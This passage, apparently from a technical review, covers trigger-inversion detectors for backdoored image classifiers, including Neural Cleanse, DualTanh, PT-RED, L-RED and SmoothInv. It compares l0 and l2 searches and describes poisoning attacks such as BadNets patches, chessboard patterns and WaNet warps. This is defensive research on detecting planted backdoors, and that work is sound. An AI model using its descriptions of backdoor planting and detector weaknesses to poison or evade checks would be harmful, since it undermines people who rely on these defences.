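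The Carlini–Wagner triggers changed few pixels but almost never worked. The search targeted a 90% success rate on the 50 images supplied, so it may have fitted the changes to those images. The method works well on single images, but this success did not carry over to finding one change that works on new images.

Deleting faint pixels from Neural Cleanse's triggers sometimes did less harm than it had on CIFAR-10. Cutting the turtle-to-kangaroo trigger from about 27,000 pixels to 822 lowered its success rate from 28% to 22%. DualTanh's trigger of the same size reached 70%. The loss of faint pixels explains only a little of the difference here, which arose mostly because Neural Cleanse failed to find the right strong pixels.

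Eight pairs on one network is a small test. ImageNet's standard validation set has only 50 images per class, so one image changes a success rate by two percentage points. Still, the difference in trigger size is far too large for this to explain.

### Rescaling and rotation

A trigger that someone prints and photographs has to work despite small changes in size and angle. On ImageNet, the success rate of most Neural Cleanse triggers fell to near zero when Tao and colleagues shrank the stamped image to 96% of its size or rotated it by 2 degrees. DualTanh's triggers were less affected, and the kangaroo trigger still worked on around 40% of turtle images after most of the transformations.

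Faint changes probably suffer more because they depend on exact alignment. A rotation of 2 degrees moves a pixel at the edge of a 224-pixel image by almost four pixels. Resizing and rotating also blend neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine detail.

The researchers also included small random transformations in the search so that the triggers would have to tolerate them, which helped both methods. Across a range of rescalings and rotations of turtle images, DualTanh's triggers then averaged 47.5% and Neural Cleanse's 35.6%. For snowbird, the averages were 35.6% and 34.6%. DualTanh's advantage therefore shrinks when the search includes transformations, though its triggers remain much smaller.

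### From natural triggers to planted ones

A better optimiser does not necessarily make a better backdoor detector. It may find smaller triggers for clean labels as well as for the target label, and the defender needs a wide gap between the two sizes.

Tao and colleagues therefore tested DualTanh on backdoored networks too. In two examples from TrojAI, the US government research programme on backdoors, it recovered triggers of 86 and 351 pixels, compared with 381 and 616 for Neural Cleanse. They then used DualTanh in K-Arm, a scanner that normally uses Neural Cleanse's search and concentrates on the most suspicious labels. Across 300 networks, half of them backdoored, K-Arm's accuracy stayed at 85% in one round of the programme and rose by one and two percentage points in two others. K-Arm was already accurate, which limited the possible improvement, but the gain is very small compared with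 the difference in trigger size.

DualTanh's advantage was clearer for natural triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao and colleagues scanned 56 networks that nobody had attacked. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural patch triggers with high success rates, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65.

The same study introduced detectors that found 315. This total includes triggers that change the whole image, so it does not show that the new detectors are better at finding patches. The patch detector again uses a mask, but penalises it by k·(‖m‖₀/β)ᵇ, where β is the largest number of changed pixels allowed and b is greater than 1. The penalty rises steeply as the trigger approaches the limit. The mask and pattern can also vary from image to image, so the detector can look for triggers that change position.

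### Has anything replaced DualTanh?

No trigger search from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced DualTanh for finding a fixed patch with the fewest pixels. Research on trigger inversion has mostly turned to other problems. *UNICORN* (2023) searches for triggers in several forms, including image filters, and compares its method with Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, TABOR and one other method, but not DualTanh. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) recovers a trigger from one image, also without a mask.

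More recent methods for CLIP don't minimise the number of changed pixels either. *InverTune* (2025) keeps a mask and a pattern but extends them to triggers spread over the whole image. *CLIP-Inspector* lets every pixel change but limits each change to 4 levels out of 255. For models that locate objects in a scene, Reese and colleagues describe ODSCAN, which keeps the trigger compact by restricting it to a polygon during the search. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the test against Neural Cleanse still minimises the mask's l1 norm, with a small added penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values.

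The l0 norm has received more attention from researchers who attack single images. The σ-zero attack of Cinà and colleagues replaces the count with a smooth formula:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to one entry of the input, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum is close to the true count when most changes are either large or negligible.

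Cinà and colleagues found that this formula alone left small changes in every entry, much as an l1 mask can. σ-zero therefore sets all changes below a threshold to zero after each step. It raises the threshold while the attack is working and lowers it when the attack fails. An entry set to zero can change again at the next step, so σ-zero avoids the permanent deletions of the Carlini–Wagner procedure. On an ordinary ImageNet network, it typically changed five entries and took 1.2 seconds per image, while the closest competitor changed seven and took almost four minutes.

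Adapting σ-zero to trigger inversion would mean optimising one change over many images towards a single label. The Carlini–Wagner procedure failed on ImageNet, so σ-zero's results might not carry over.

Hard thresholding has already produced universal perturbations with few pixels. After each step, it keeps a fixed number of the largest changes and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses the l0 norm in advance. *Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning* (2024) used it to find a single perturbation that makes a network assign more handwritten digits to a chosen label. *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) applied a gradient-free version to CIFAR-10, testing each perturbation on ten images from one class. Both used the technique to attack networks, but a defender could run the same kind of search for every label at a fixed number of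 pixels and compare the success rates, whereas Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and compares sizes.

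## Searching for the smallest total change

A mask suits a trigger that covers only a few pixels. But an attacker can also add a pattern to the whole image that is too faint to see. For example, a chessboard pattern might brighten every second pixel of a 32 × 32 photograph by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly one brightness level out of 255. This changes 512 of the 1,024 pixels, so the pattern counts as large in a search for few changed pixels, even though its l2 norm is only 0.2.

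### Adding a pattern without a mask

To look for faint patterns, the defender can drop the mask and add the same array of numbers, v, to every image:

x′ = clip(x + v)

For a 32 × 32 colour image, v has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value, and each entry can be positive or negative. Except where values are clipped at 0 or 1, every image changes by exactly v, so the l2 norm of v directly measures the total change.

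Neural Cleanse's stamping formula can only approximate such a pattern, because it moves each pixel towards a fixed colour. With a white pattern and a mask value of 0.01, a black pixel becomes 0.01 brighter, a mid-grey pixel 0.005 brighter, and a white pixel doesn't change. Conversely, addition can't put the same grey patch on different pictures, as with DualTanh.

### The search for one pair of classes

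*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, builds a detector on the additive formula. Later work calls this detector PT-RED. For a source class s and a target label t, it searches for the smallest perturbation v that makes the classifier label at least a fraction π of the source images as t. The main experiments used π = 80%.

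Like the l0 norm, this share has no useful gradient, so the search instead lowers a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to fall as more images flip:

J(v) = −(average of p(t | x′) over the source images)

Here p(t | x′) is the probability that the network gives to label t for the changed image. The search then runs as follows:

1. Set every entry of v to zero.
2. Calculate the gradient of J and move v a small step against it: v ← v − δ·∇J(v).
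3. Count the share of source images that the network now assigns to t.
4. Stop as soon as this share reaches π. Otherwise, return to step 2.

J does not penalise a large v. Instead, v stays small because it starts at zero and the search stops at the first success. Each step also follows the direction in which J falls fastest for a given l2 length, so the search lowers J a lot while adding little to the l2 norm. The researchers considered an explicit penalty but wanted to avoid tuning its weight, which Neural Cleanse has to do for its weight λ. As a result, v is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, but detection only requires it to be much smaller for a backdoored pair than for the others.

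If the step size δ is too small, the search takes very long, but if it is too large, a single step may carry the share far past π and leave v much larger than necessary. The researchers suggest a line search, which tries several step lengths and picks a suitable one. They also cap the size of v so that the search ends even if the share never reaches π.

J still counts images that have already flipped, so each step partly optimizes for images that no longer need it. The researchers tried leaving these images out and, separately, using only source images that the network classifies correctly. Neither change made much difference to detection.

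Searching by class pair can catch a trigger that works on only one source class, which a pooled search like Neural Cleanse's may miss. An attacker might choose such a trigger because poisoning images from many classes makes the attack easier to notice. Searching by pair also gives the later statistical test 90 norms for a ten-class network instead of ten.

A pair of classes can look suspicious even when the network has no backdoor. If a clean network already mistakes some cars for trucks, the search starts partway to π and needs a smaller v. To correct for this, the method fits a curve to the share of flipped images at each norm during the search, estimates the norm that would have produced the initial confusion, and adds it to the norm the search found.

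### One hundred test networks

The researchers tested PT-RED on 100 CIFAR-10 networks, in four groups of 25. They tried backdoor patterns of various strengths and chose the faintest that still worked reliably. In one group, the pattern changed one colour value by about 0.3 in each of four randomly chosen pixels, for an l2 norm of 0.6. Two groups had the chessboard pattern with an l2 norm of 0.2, and the last group had no backdoor.

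In the four-pixel group and one chessboard group, the attacker added the pattern to 1,000 pictures of cars and labelled them as trucks. In the other chessboard group, the attacker poisoned 900 images, 100 from each of the nine classes other than the target. The average attack success rate was between 97% and 99% in each group, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

The defender had 100 clean images per class. For each method, the table shows how many of the 25 networks in each group it flagged correctly, with false alarms in the last row.

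| Group | PT-RED | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with an l2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 23 (92%) | 9 (36%) | 14 (56%) |
| Chessboard, one source class | 23 (92%) | 4 (16%) | 16 (64%) |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 25 (100%) | 25 (100%) | 25 (100%) |
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 4 (16%) | 7 (28%) |

PT-RED had to identify a correct source class as well as the target label, while Neural Cleanse only had to identify the label. In the chessboard group with one source class, PT-RED found the right label in all 25 networks but named the wrong source class in two. The planted trigger also worked on more than 88% of images from the classes PT-RED wrongly named, a spillover the researchers call "collateral damage".

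Neural Cleanse caught every chessboard backdoor that worked on all nine source classes, so a search with a mask can detect a faint, image-wide trigger. It struggled with backdoors that had only one source class. Penalising the mask's l2 norm instead of its l1 norm helped, but raised false alarms from four to seven. For PT-RED, the norm used in the final comparison hardly mattered. When the researchers measured its recovered patterns with the l1 norm, it caught all 25 four-pixel backdoors and did equally well on the other groups. Much of PT-RED's advantage here therefore seems to come from searching each pair of classes separately.

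Planting a stronger pattern did not help the attacker avoid detection. The researchers trained 25 more networks with a chessboard of norm 1.2, close to the average norm needed for a clean pair (1.24). PT-RED still detected all 25, because the networks also responded to a much weaker chessboard. The recovered patterns had an average norm of 0.10.

Ten clean images per class were enough to detect more than 80% of the four-pixel backdoors, and accuracy levelled off above about 25 images per class. PT-RED's 90 searches took no longer than Neural Cleanse's ten, since each used a ninth as many images. In the four-pixel group, PT-RED averaged 698 seconds per network and Neural Cleanse averaged 912.

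PT-RED can also add v to the output of the network's first layer instead of to the image. This version detected 22 of the four-pixel backdoors and all 50 chessboard backdoors, with no false alarms. It also detected an attack that brightened every second pixel by 2% of its own value. When the attacker pasted a patch over the image, only the first-layer version worked.

### Backdoors planted with less poison

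PT-RED's results varied more in a test six years later. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) poisoned as little of the training data as they could while keeping the attack success rate high. They trained ten networks for each attack and ran each detector five times on every network.

On CIFAR-10, PT-RED identified the target label in every run for the chessboard and one-pixel triggers, whether the attack used one source class or all nine. For a BadNets patch, it succeeded in only 10% of runs with one source class and none with nine, while Neural Cleanse succeeded in 94% and 90%, respectively. PT-RED's poor results on the patch are expected, because the attacker replaced pixels and PT-RED models the trigger as a fixed pattern added to the image.

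PT-RED also raised a false alarm in 38% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 networks, although it had raised none on the 25 clean networks in the 2019 experiment. The defender had 100 clean images per class both times, but the networks were different. The 2019 result is therefore weak evidence of how often PT-RED would raise false alarms on other networks.

Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to the ordinary features of each class. A small change may be enough to reach a clean label with very distinctive features, and the change needed for a weak backdoor may not be noticeably smaller. Their method, class subspace orthogonalization, first learns which features inside the network identify clean images of label t. During the search, it penalises v for making the source images' features resemble these. This prevents the search from reaching a label through its ordinary features, but it can still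 reach a backdoored label through the trigger's features.

With this penalty, the share of runs in which PT-RED correctly cleared clean networks rose from 62% to 72% on CIFAR-10 and from 42% to 66% on traffic signs. Detection of the CIFAR-10 patch rose from 0% to 54% when all classes were source classes, but only from 10% to 12% when there was a single source class. The penalty can't make up for the additive formula's difficulty with patches.

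### One search for each target label

A network with 100 classes has 9,900 class pairs. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, replaced the pair searches with one search for each target label, which would need only 100. Each search pools the images from all other classes, but also learns how much weight to give each class. It looks for the smallest v that satisfies

Q = Σ wₛ·qₛ(v) ≥ π

where qₛ(v) is the share of images from class s that v sends to the target label, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. If the trigger only works on cars, the weight can shift to cars so that the other classes hardly count.

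The weights start equal. The search alternates between moving v a fixed l2 distance and resetting each weight in proportion to exp(qₛ/T), where T = −log Q. As more images flip, Q rises and T falls, which makes the weights more sensitive to differences between classes.

For example, suppose there are three possible source classes and an early v flips 60%, 20% and 10% of their images. With equal weights, Q is 0.30 and T is 1.20, so the new weights are 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. Later, v might flip 95%, 30% and 20%. If Q has reached 0.80 by then, T is 0.22 and the weights become 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03. The weights shift gradually because a class without a backdoor can briefly have the highest flip rate at the start, and giving it all the weight then would lock the search onto the wrong class.

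Xiang and colleagues tested this on 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with one, three or nine source classes, and on ten clean ones. With eight clean images per class, L-RED detected all 60 backdoors with no false alarms, while PT-RED detected 29 and raised three false alarms. A version of L-RED with fixed, equal weights detected all 20 backdoors that had nine source classes, but only four of the 20 that had one. This confirms that pooling classes is a problem even for an additive search. PT-RED needs more than eight images per class, so the comparison mainly shows how the methods perform with little data.

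L-RED saved time because it needed fewer images per class. Cutting the number of searches from 90 to ten did not save time by itself, because each search used nine times as many images. With eight images per class, L-RED averaged between 482 and 636 seconds, depending on the group of networks, and PT-RED averaged between 394 and 541. With two per class, L-RED took less than 170 seconds and still detected 56 of the 60 backdoors, with one false alarm. On a network with 100 classes, it took less than three hours with one image per class, while PT-RED would have needed several days.

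### Finding the poisoned training images

Subtracting an additive trigger from a poisoned image largely restores the original. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) used this to clean a training set in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. They assume the defender controls training and has all the data but doesn't know which images, if any, are poisoned.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. Suppose the network learns a backdoor that makes it classify cars with a trigger as trucks. Some of the training images labelled "truck" are then cars with the trigger added. If the defender subtracts the trigger, the network should classify these images as cars, but a small subtraction should rarely change its prediction for a real truck.

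The search therefore looks for a v that works in both directions. For each pair of classes, it maximises the sum of two averages:

- log p(t | clip(x + v)), over the images labelled s
- log(1 − p(t | clip(x − v))), over the images labelled t

The search starts with v at zero and stops when v flips 95% of the images labelled s. Without the requirement on subtraction, it may recover only a few patches of a chessboard trigger. These patches would flip clean images, but subtracting them would leave most of the trigger in the poisoned ones. After identifying a backdoored pair, the defender subtracts its v from every training image labelled t, discards the images whose prediction changes, and trains a new network on the rest.

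Xiang and colleagues tried 18 attacks on each of two network designs. They detected all 36 backdoors, identified the correct target label each time, and raised one false alarm on 12 clean networks. The method removed between 83% and 100% of the poisoned images, along with up to 21% of the clean images in the target class. Retraining lowered the attack success rate from between 86% and 99.9% to at most 4.9% without harming clean accuracy. The clean-up worked even when some poisoned images remained, probably because too few remained for the network to learn the trigger.

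### Starting from a universal perturbation

Other detectors start with an existing attack algorithm for computing universal perturbations. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) adapts the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to target one label at a time.

Their method goes through a small set of clean images. If the network does not assign the candidate label to an image with the current pattern applied, the method finds the smallest further change, measured by the l2 norm, that produces that label and adds it to the pattern. It then keeps the whole pattern within a size limit. The paper does not fix which norm this limit uses. The loop continues until the pattern works on a chosen share of the images (60% in the experiments).

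Universal Soldier uses the l2 norm only to build this initial pattern, which becomes the starting point for a search over a mask and a pattern. The search rewards classification as the target label and penalises both the mask's l1 norm and visual differences from the original image. The detector then compares the l1 norms of the recovered triggers across labels. In one network with a BadNets backdoor, the norm was 4.49 for the target label and averaged 53.76 for the others.

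In Xu and colleagues' detailed results, Universal Soldier detected a total of 171 of 175 backdoored networks, although their conclusion gives the figure as 157 of 160. Neural Cleanse detected 148 of the same 175. More than half of the difference comes from 15 networks whose trigger covers the whole image and varies with the input, all of which Neural Cleanse missed and Universal Soldier detected.

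That gap may be due more to how Neural Cleanse ran than to its limits. The triggers it recovered for these networks had an average norm of 0.0, which suggests that the search shrank its masks to nothing. Yang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected the same kind of attack in 44% of runs when all classes were source classes.

On the other 160 networks, Universal Soldier caught 156 and Neural Cleanse 148. Universal Soldier used 300 to 500 clean images, while Neural Cleanse used the entire training set. Universal Soldier was also faster on one set of ImageNet networks, taking 267 seconds compared with 1,154. Its recovered triggers were sometimes larger, though. On the same networks, their average l1 norm was 461, compared with 277 for Neural Cleanse.

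Xu and colleagues add that similar networks can share the same starting pattern, so the defender needs to compute it only once. This saves time, but a pattern computed on one network can't contain a backdoor that exists only in another. The second search would then have to find the trigger by itself.

*CLIP-Inspector* also adds one pattern to many images, but caps each change at 4 brightness levels instead of limiting the total. Using unlabelled images unrelated to the network's task, it searches for a pattern that raises the target label's score as far as possible above the highest competing score. Since the cap is the same for every label, the method compares labels by success rate on new images instead of by norm. The cap allows the faint chessboard but rules out the four-pixel pattern, which changes single values by about 77 levels.

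### Faint triggers and smooth triggers

A pattern with a small l2 norm is faint but not necessarily smooth. The norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, not their positions, so shuffling the pixels of v doesn't change it. Brightening every pixel by 0.0036 gives an l2 norm of 0.2, the same as the chessboard's, even though neighbouring pixels in the chessboard always differ. PT-RED recovered the chessboard without blurring it into an even tint.

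An l2 search will therefore return a smooth trigger, such as a slight tint, mainly where the network responds to one. Otherwise, something else in the search has to favour smoothness. TABOR's penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels does this directly, because it is zero for an even tint and positive for a chessboard.

Another option is to change the network's response by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of an image. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* describes SmoothInv, which starts from a single clean image and limits the l2 norm of v to a fixed value of 5 or 10. It adds random noise to 40 copies of the image and follows the gradient of the network's average prediction for them. A change that only works in exact combination with the original pixels tends to fail on the noisy copies, so the search is more likely to find features that still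 work when noise is added.

For a network whose trigger was a green polygon, SmoothInv produced a concentrated green area on the object in the picture, where the attacker had placed the polygon. Across four backdoored networks, the recovered patterns worked on 88% to 99.5% of other images. With the same l2 limit but no added noise, the rates were 36% to 85%, so the improvement came from averaging over the noise.

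Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv only on patch triggers, and say that it does not work for warps, image filters or imperceptible patterns tailored to each image. They suspect that l2-bounded changes suit only patches, but PT-RED's success with the chessboard shows that they can also suit fixed additive patterns. SmoothInv might still miss such a faint pattern, because it averages over noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.12, more than 20 times the chessboard's change to a pixel.

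## How the choice of norm shapes the recovered trigger

Searching for a trigger that changes few pixels (small l0 norm) and searching for one that makes a small total change (small l2 norm) can give different results on the same network, and sometimes only one of them exposes the backdoor. An example small enough to solve by hand shows how this happens.

### A score with 100 weights

Take a tiny grey image of 100 pixels, and suppose that the score for a label is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with positive weights w₁ to w₁₀₀. Changing pixel i by δᵢ then raises the score by wᵢδᵢ. Each pixel may change by at most 1, and the image switches to the label once the score has risen by 4. The defender wants the smallest change for which

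w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₁₀₀δ₁₀₀ ≥ 4

If "smallest" means the fewest changed pixels, the amount each pixel changes does not affect the trigger's size. Each pixel in the trigger can therefore change by the full 1 and add its whole weight to the score. The l0 solution consists of the pixels with the largest weights, added in descending order until the weights total at least 4.

For the l2 norm, the answer comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result that the sum above can never exceed ‖w‖·‖δ‖. Here ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm of the change and ‖w‖ is the l2 norm of the weights. Since the sum has to reach 4,

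‖δ‖ ≥ 4 / ‖w‖

The change reaches this minimum only when it is proportional to the weights: δᵢ = 4wᵢ/‖w‖². The l2 solution therefore changes all 100 pixels, and a pixel with ten times the weight changes ten times as much. (In the cases below, no pixel goes over the limit of 1.)

If every clean label has a weight of 0.1 on each of the 100 pixels, the norm of its weights is ‖w‖ = √(100 × 0.01) = 1, and reaching it takes a change to 40 pixels or a change with an l2 norm of 4.0. A patch backdoor raises four of the target label's weights to 1, so changing those four pixels is enough to reach the target. The norm of the target label's weights rises to √(4 + 0.96) = 2.23, so the l2 norm of the smallest change falls to 1.80.

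For a pervasive backdoor, suppose instead that every clean label has four weights of 1 and 96 of 0.1, as a class with one distinctive feature might. Reaching a clean label takes four pixels, or an l2 norm of 1.80. The backdoor adds 0.2 to all 100 of the target label's weights. The three strongest pixels then contribute 3.6, which is not enough, so reaching the target label also takes four pixels. But ‖w‖ rises to √(4 × 1.44 + 96 × 0.09) = 3.79, so the required l2 norm falls to 1.05.

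| Backdoor | Norm | Clean label | Target label | Clean ÷ target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | l0 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| Patch | l2 | 4.0 | 1.80 | 2.2 |
| Pervasive | l0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Pervasive | l2 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.7 |

Both norms reveal the patch backdoor, l0 far more clearly, but only l2 reveals the pervasive one. The target label in the patch case has exactly the same weights as a clean label in the pervasive case, so a four-pixel trigger suggests a backdoor in only the first network.

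The l1 norm behaves much like l0 here. It counts each unit of change equally, whichever pixel it falls on, so the smallest trigger again uses the largest weights first. With the patch, the l1 size falls from 40 to 4. With the pervasive backdoor, it falls only from 4 to 3.33, because the search changes three pixels fully and a fourth by a third.

The two norms also recover different patterns. For the patch backdoor, the l2 search changes the four important pixels by 0.81 and each of the others by 0.08, so faint changes surround the patch. For the pervasive backdoor, suppose the attacker's trigger brightens every pixel by 0.12, just enough to raise the score by 4. The l0 search returns the same four strong pixels it would return without the backdoor. The l2 search changes those four by 0.33 and the other 96 by 0.08, so its pattern mixes the planted trigger with the class's ordinary feature.

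### What the example leaves out

A linear score responds to a given change in the same way for every image. In a real network, the effect of changing a pixel depends on the rest of the image, which makes it harder to find a single change that works across images. Trigger inversion relies on this being hard for clean labels, and the example leaves out that difficulty.

The pixels in the example also contribute separately, but a network can learn to respond to a combination, such as a complete white square, and hardly react to half the square or to a grey one. On such a network, an l2 search cannot freely replace a strong change in a few pixels with a weak change in many.

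Finally, the example has an exact solution, whereas a real search has to follow gradients and may get stuck. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the GRASP researchers found that a backdoored network's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. Inexact copies of the trigger therefore still work, so a gradient search has a wide target region. The linear example can't represent this because its slope is the same everywhere.

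The clean weights are invented, so the example doesn't show which case is more realistic. But clean labels in real image classifiers sometimes have very small l0 triggers. The 39 pixels that made the classifier label planes as dogs on CIFAR-10 were less than 4% of the image.

### The same reversal in real patterns

The two triggers tested in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* also rank in opposite orders of size under the l0 and l2 norms. In trial runs to find the faintest reliable version of each, the image-wide chessboard needed an l2 norm of only 0.2, with an attack success rate of 95.9%. The four-pixel pattern needed 0.6, with a success rate of 99.3%. At lower norms, its success rate varied widely, probably because some of the randomly chosen pixels lay in noisy parts of the pictures.

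| Measure | Four pixels | Chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels (l0) | 4 | 512 |
| l1 norm | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| l2 norm | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Change to each affected value | about 0.3 | about 0.005 |

The chessboard is 128 times as large as the four-pixel pattern under the l0 norm, but a third as large under l2. Under l1, the chessboard is 6.5 times as large.

A defender, however, compares each of these patterns with the changes that clean labels need, not with the other pattern. PT-RED, the additive search from the same paper, detected the chessboard just as well when the researchers measured its recovered patterns by their l1 norm. This is probably because the chessboard's l1 norm was still small next to those of the clean changes. In one set of their networks, clean pairs of classes needed changes with an average l2 norm of 1.24. A change of that norm spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values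 has an l1 norm of 69, compared with 7.8 for the chessboard. Measuring by another norm did not alter the patterns themselves, which PT-RED had already found with a search that let every value change.

Changing the norm inside the search had more effect. Penalising the mask's l2 norm instead of its l1 norm helped Neural Cleanse more with the single-source chessboard than with the four-pixel pattern. This fits the linear example, but that example doesn't explain why l2 also did better on the four-pixel pattern. Some of the gain may come from raising more alarms overall, since false alarms also increased.

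The match between norm and trigger is even weaker in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 16 backdoor removal methods against eight attacks. The paper points out that choosing a norm and a limit for the recovered trigger means making an assumption about the attacker's trigger. But methods with an l1 constraint did not remove sparse triggers significantly better than methods with an l2 constraint, and an l2 constraint did not guarantee success against smoother triggers.

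This is only weak evidence about the norms themselves. Dunnett and colleagues classify three methods as using l1, but they ran only one of them, Neural Cleanse, and only on CIFAR-10. The methods also differ in how they repair the network after finding a trigger, and a method that recovers a good trigger can still repair the network poorly.

### How closely recovered triggers match planted ones

The size bound says only that the smallest working trigger is no larger than the planted one. In the six networks that Wang and colleagues tested, the recovered mask was sometimes nearly as large as the original and sometimes less than a tenth of its size:

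| Network | Planted mask | Recovered mask | Recovered ÷ planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, in which case the most effective trigger differs slightly from the original. On the colour images, for example, the recovered versions of the white squares contained many non-white pixels. The search also penalises size, so it removes pixels that the backdoor does not need.

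The linear example shows how such redundancy arises. If the backdoor had raised eight weights to 1 instead of four, the attacker's eight-pixel patch would raise the score by 8, twice as much as necessary, but an l0 search would still return four pixels. PubFig's 24 × 24 square may also have had more pixels than it needed. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered trigger also looked different and was in a different place, so it was not a trimmed copy of the original.

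If every weight in the linear example doubles, an l2 search finds the same pattern with each δᵢ halved, whereas an l0 search would need fewer pixels. Consistent with this, the triggers PT-RED recovered for the unnecessarily strong chessboard were still chessboards, at about a twelfth of the planted strength.

Even so, the recovered chessboards were not exact scaled-down copies of the attacker's pattern. The original only brightened pixels, but the recovered pattern in the illustrated example darkened nearly half of them. This makes sense if the network responds to the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Brightening every second pixel by 0.005 produces the same contrast as brightening half the pixels by 0.0025 and darkening the rest by 0.0025. The second version changes twice as many pixels, but its l2 norm is 29% lower.

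PT-RED recovered the four-pixel trigger less accurately. In the illustrated case, it mostly changed the area around one of the four planted pixels and largely ignored the other three. The network apparently relied on that one area, although the attacker had changed all four pixels by similar amounts. A defender could learn from the recovered pattern which label the attacker chose, but would get a poor idea of what the poisoned images looked like.

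The position of a recovered trigger is sometimes useless for judging how well it matches the original. In the TrojAI networks that Tao and colleagues scanned, the trainers had placed the trigger at random locations so that it would work anywhere in the picture. A search can therefore correctly return the trigger at any location.

### Warping backdoors that an l0 search detected

The linear example suggests that an l0 search should miss triggers that alter the whole image. WaNet, an attack that Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, is a good test. Its trigger is an elastic warp that bends the picture slightly, which *UNICORN* describes as nearly imperceptible to people. Because a warp moves existing content, the change to each pixel differs from picture to picture, and no fixed patch or additive pattern can reproduce it. The attacker also controls training and can use it to make the backdoor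 harder to detect.

Tao and colleagues downloaded WaNet's public networks, one for each of four datasets, and searched them for triggers with Neural Cleanse and with their own method, DualTanh, which looks for triggers that change few pixels. They compared the results by the anomaly index, which measures how far a label's trigger size lies from the median over all labels. A value above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

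| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | DualTanh |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 1.03 | 3.04 |

DualTanh detected all four backdoors, while Neural Cleanse detected none. After inspecting the results, Tao and colleagues attributed the difference to low-level features, such as curly lines, that the networks had learned from the warped images. A few well-chosen pixels can imitate a curly line, so a small trigger exists even though the attacker's own trigger covers the whole image. Neural Cleanse did not find this small trigger. The triggers it found for the target label were large and similar in size to those for clean labels.

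These networks resemble the patch case in the linear example, because training on a pervasive trigger left a few pixels with a great deal of influence. An l0 search depends on the smallest shortcut in the trained network, which may be much smaller than the trigger the attacker used. This explanation is plausible but rests on inspection. Tao and colleagues did not test it directly, for instance by drawing curly lines on clean images and checking whether the lines produced the target label.

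The same pattern appeared when the trigger was a faint perturbation across the whole image. On one CIFAR-10 network, the anomaly index was 2.28 with DualTanh and 0.77 with Neural Cleanse. The experiment had to use a reimplementation of the backdoor attack, and its trigger was larger than the one the attack's inventors reported.

The WaNet comparison tests only one backdoored network per dataset and no clean networks, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Its CIFAR-10 result is only just above the threshold. Later tests on more networks suggest that Neural Cleanse misses warps less often than these four cases imply. In *BAN* (2024), it flagged 34 of 60 CIFAR-10 networks with a WaNet backdoor, across three network designs, and none of 60 clean ones. It also flagged 59 of 60 networks with a Blend backdoor, whose trigger is a second picture mixed faintly into the whole image.

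Other searches for compact triggers had similarly mixed results. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) tested several of them on 40 WaNet networks trained on digits, traffic signs or CIFAR-10, with ten clean images per class. K-Arm, which uses Neural Cleanse's search, detected 18 of the 40, and ABS detected 23. Every trigger was a warp, so the success of a search for a small patch depends on more than the trigger's type, including what each network happened to learn from the warped images and how well the search finds it.

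## Deciding whether a recovered trigger is a planted backdoor

Trigger inversion gives a trigger size for each label or pair of classes, and the defender must then decide whether the smallest one indicates a backdoor. A fixed pixel limit would not suit every network, because the change needed to reach a clean label depends on the images and the classes. Most detectors therefore compare the trigger sizes for different labels in the same network.

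### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse makes this comparison with the anomaly index, which it calculates for each label:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

To calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD), the defender takes the distance of each trigger size from the median size, then finds the median of those distances. Wang and colleagues treat a label as backdoored if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

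Suppose the recovered triggers for a ten-class network have sizes of 16, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median size is 73.5, and the median distance from it is 7.5. The label with the size-16 trigger therefore has an index of 57.5 / (1.4826 × 7.5) = 5.2, far above the threshold. The label with the size-60 trigger has an index of only 1.2. Any trigger smaller than about 51 would count as an outlier.

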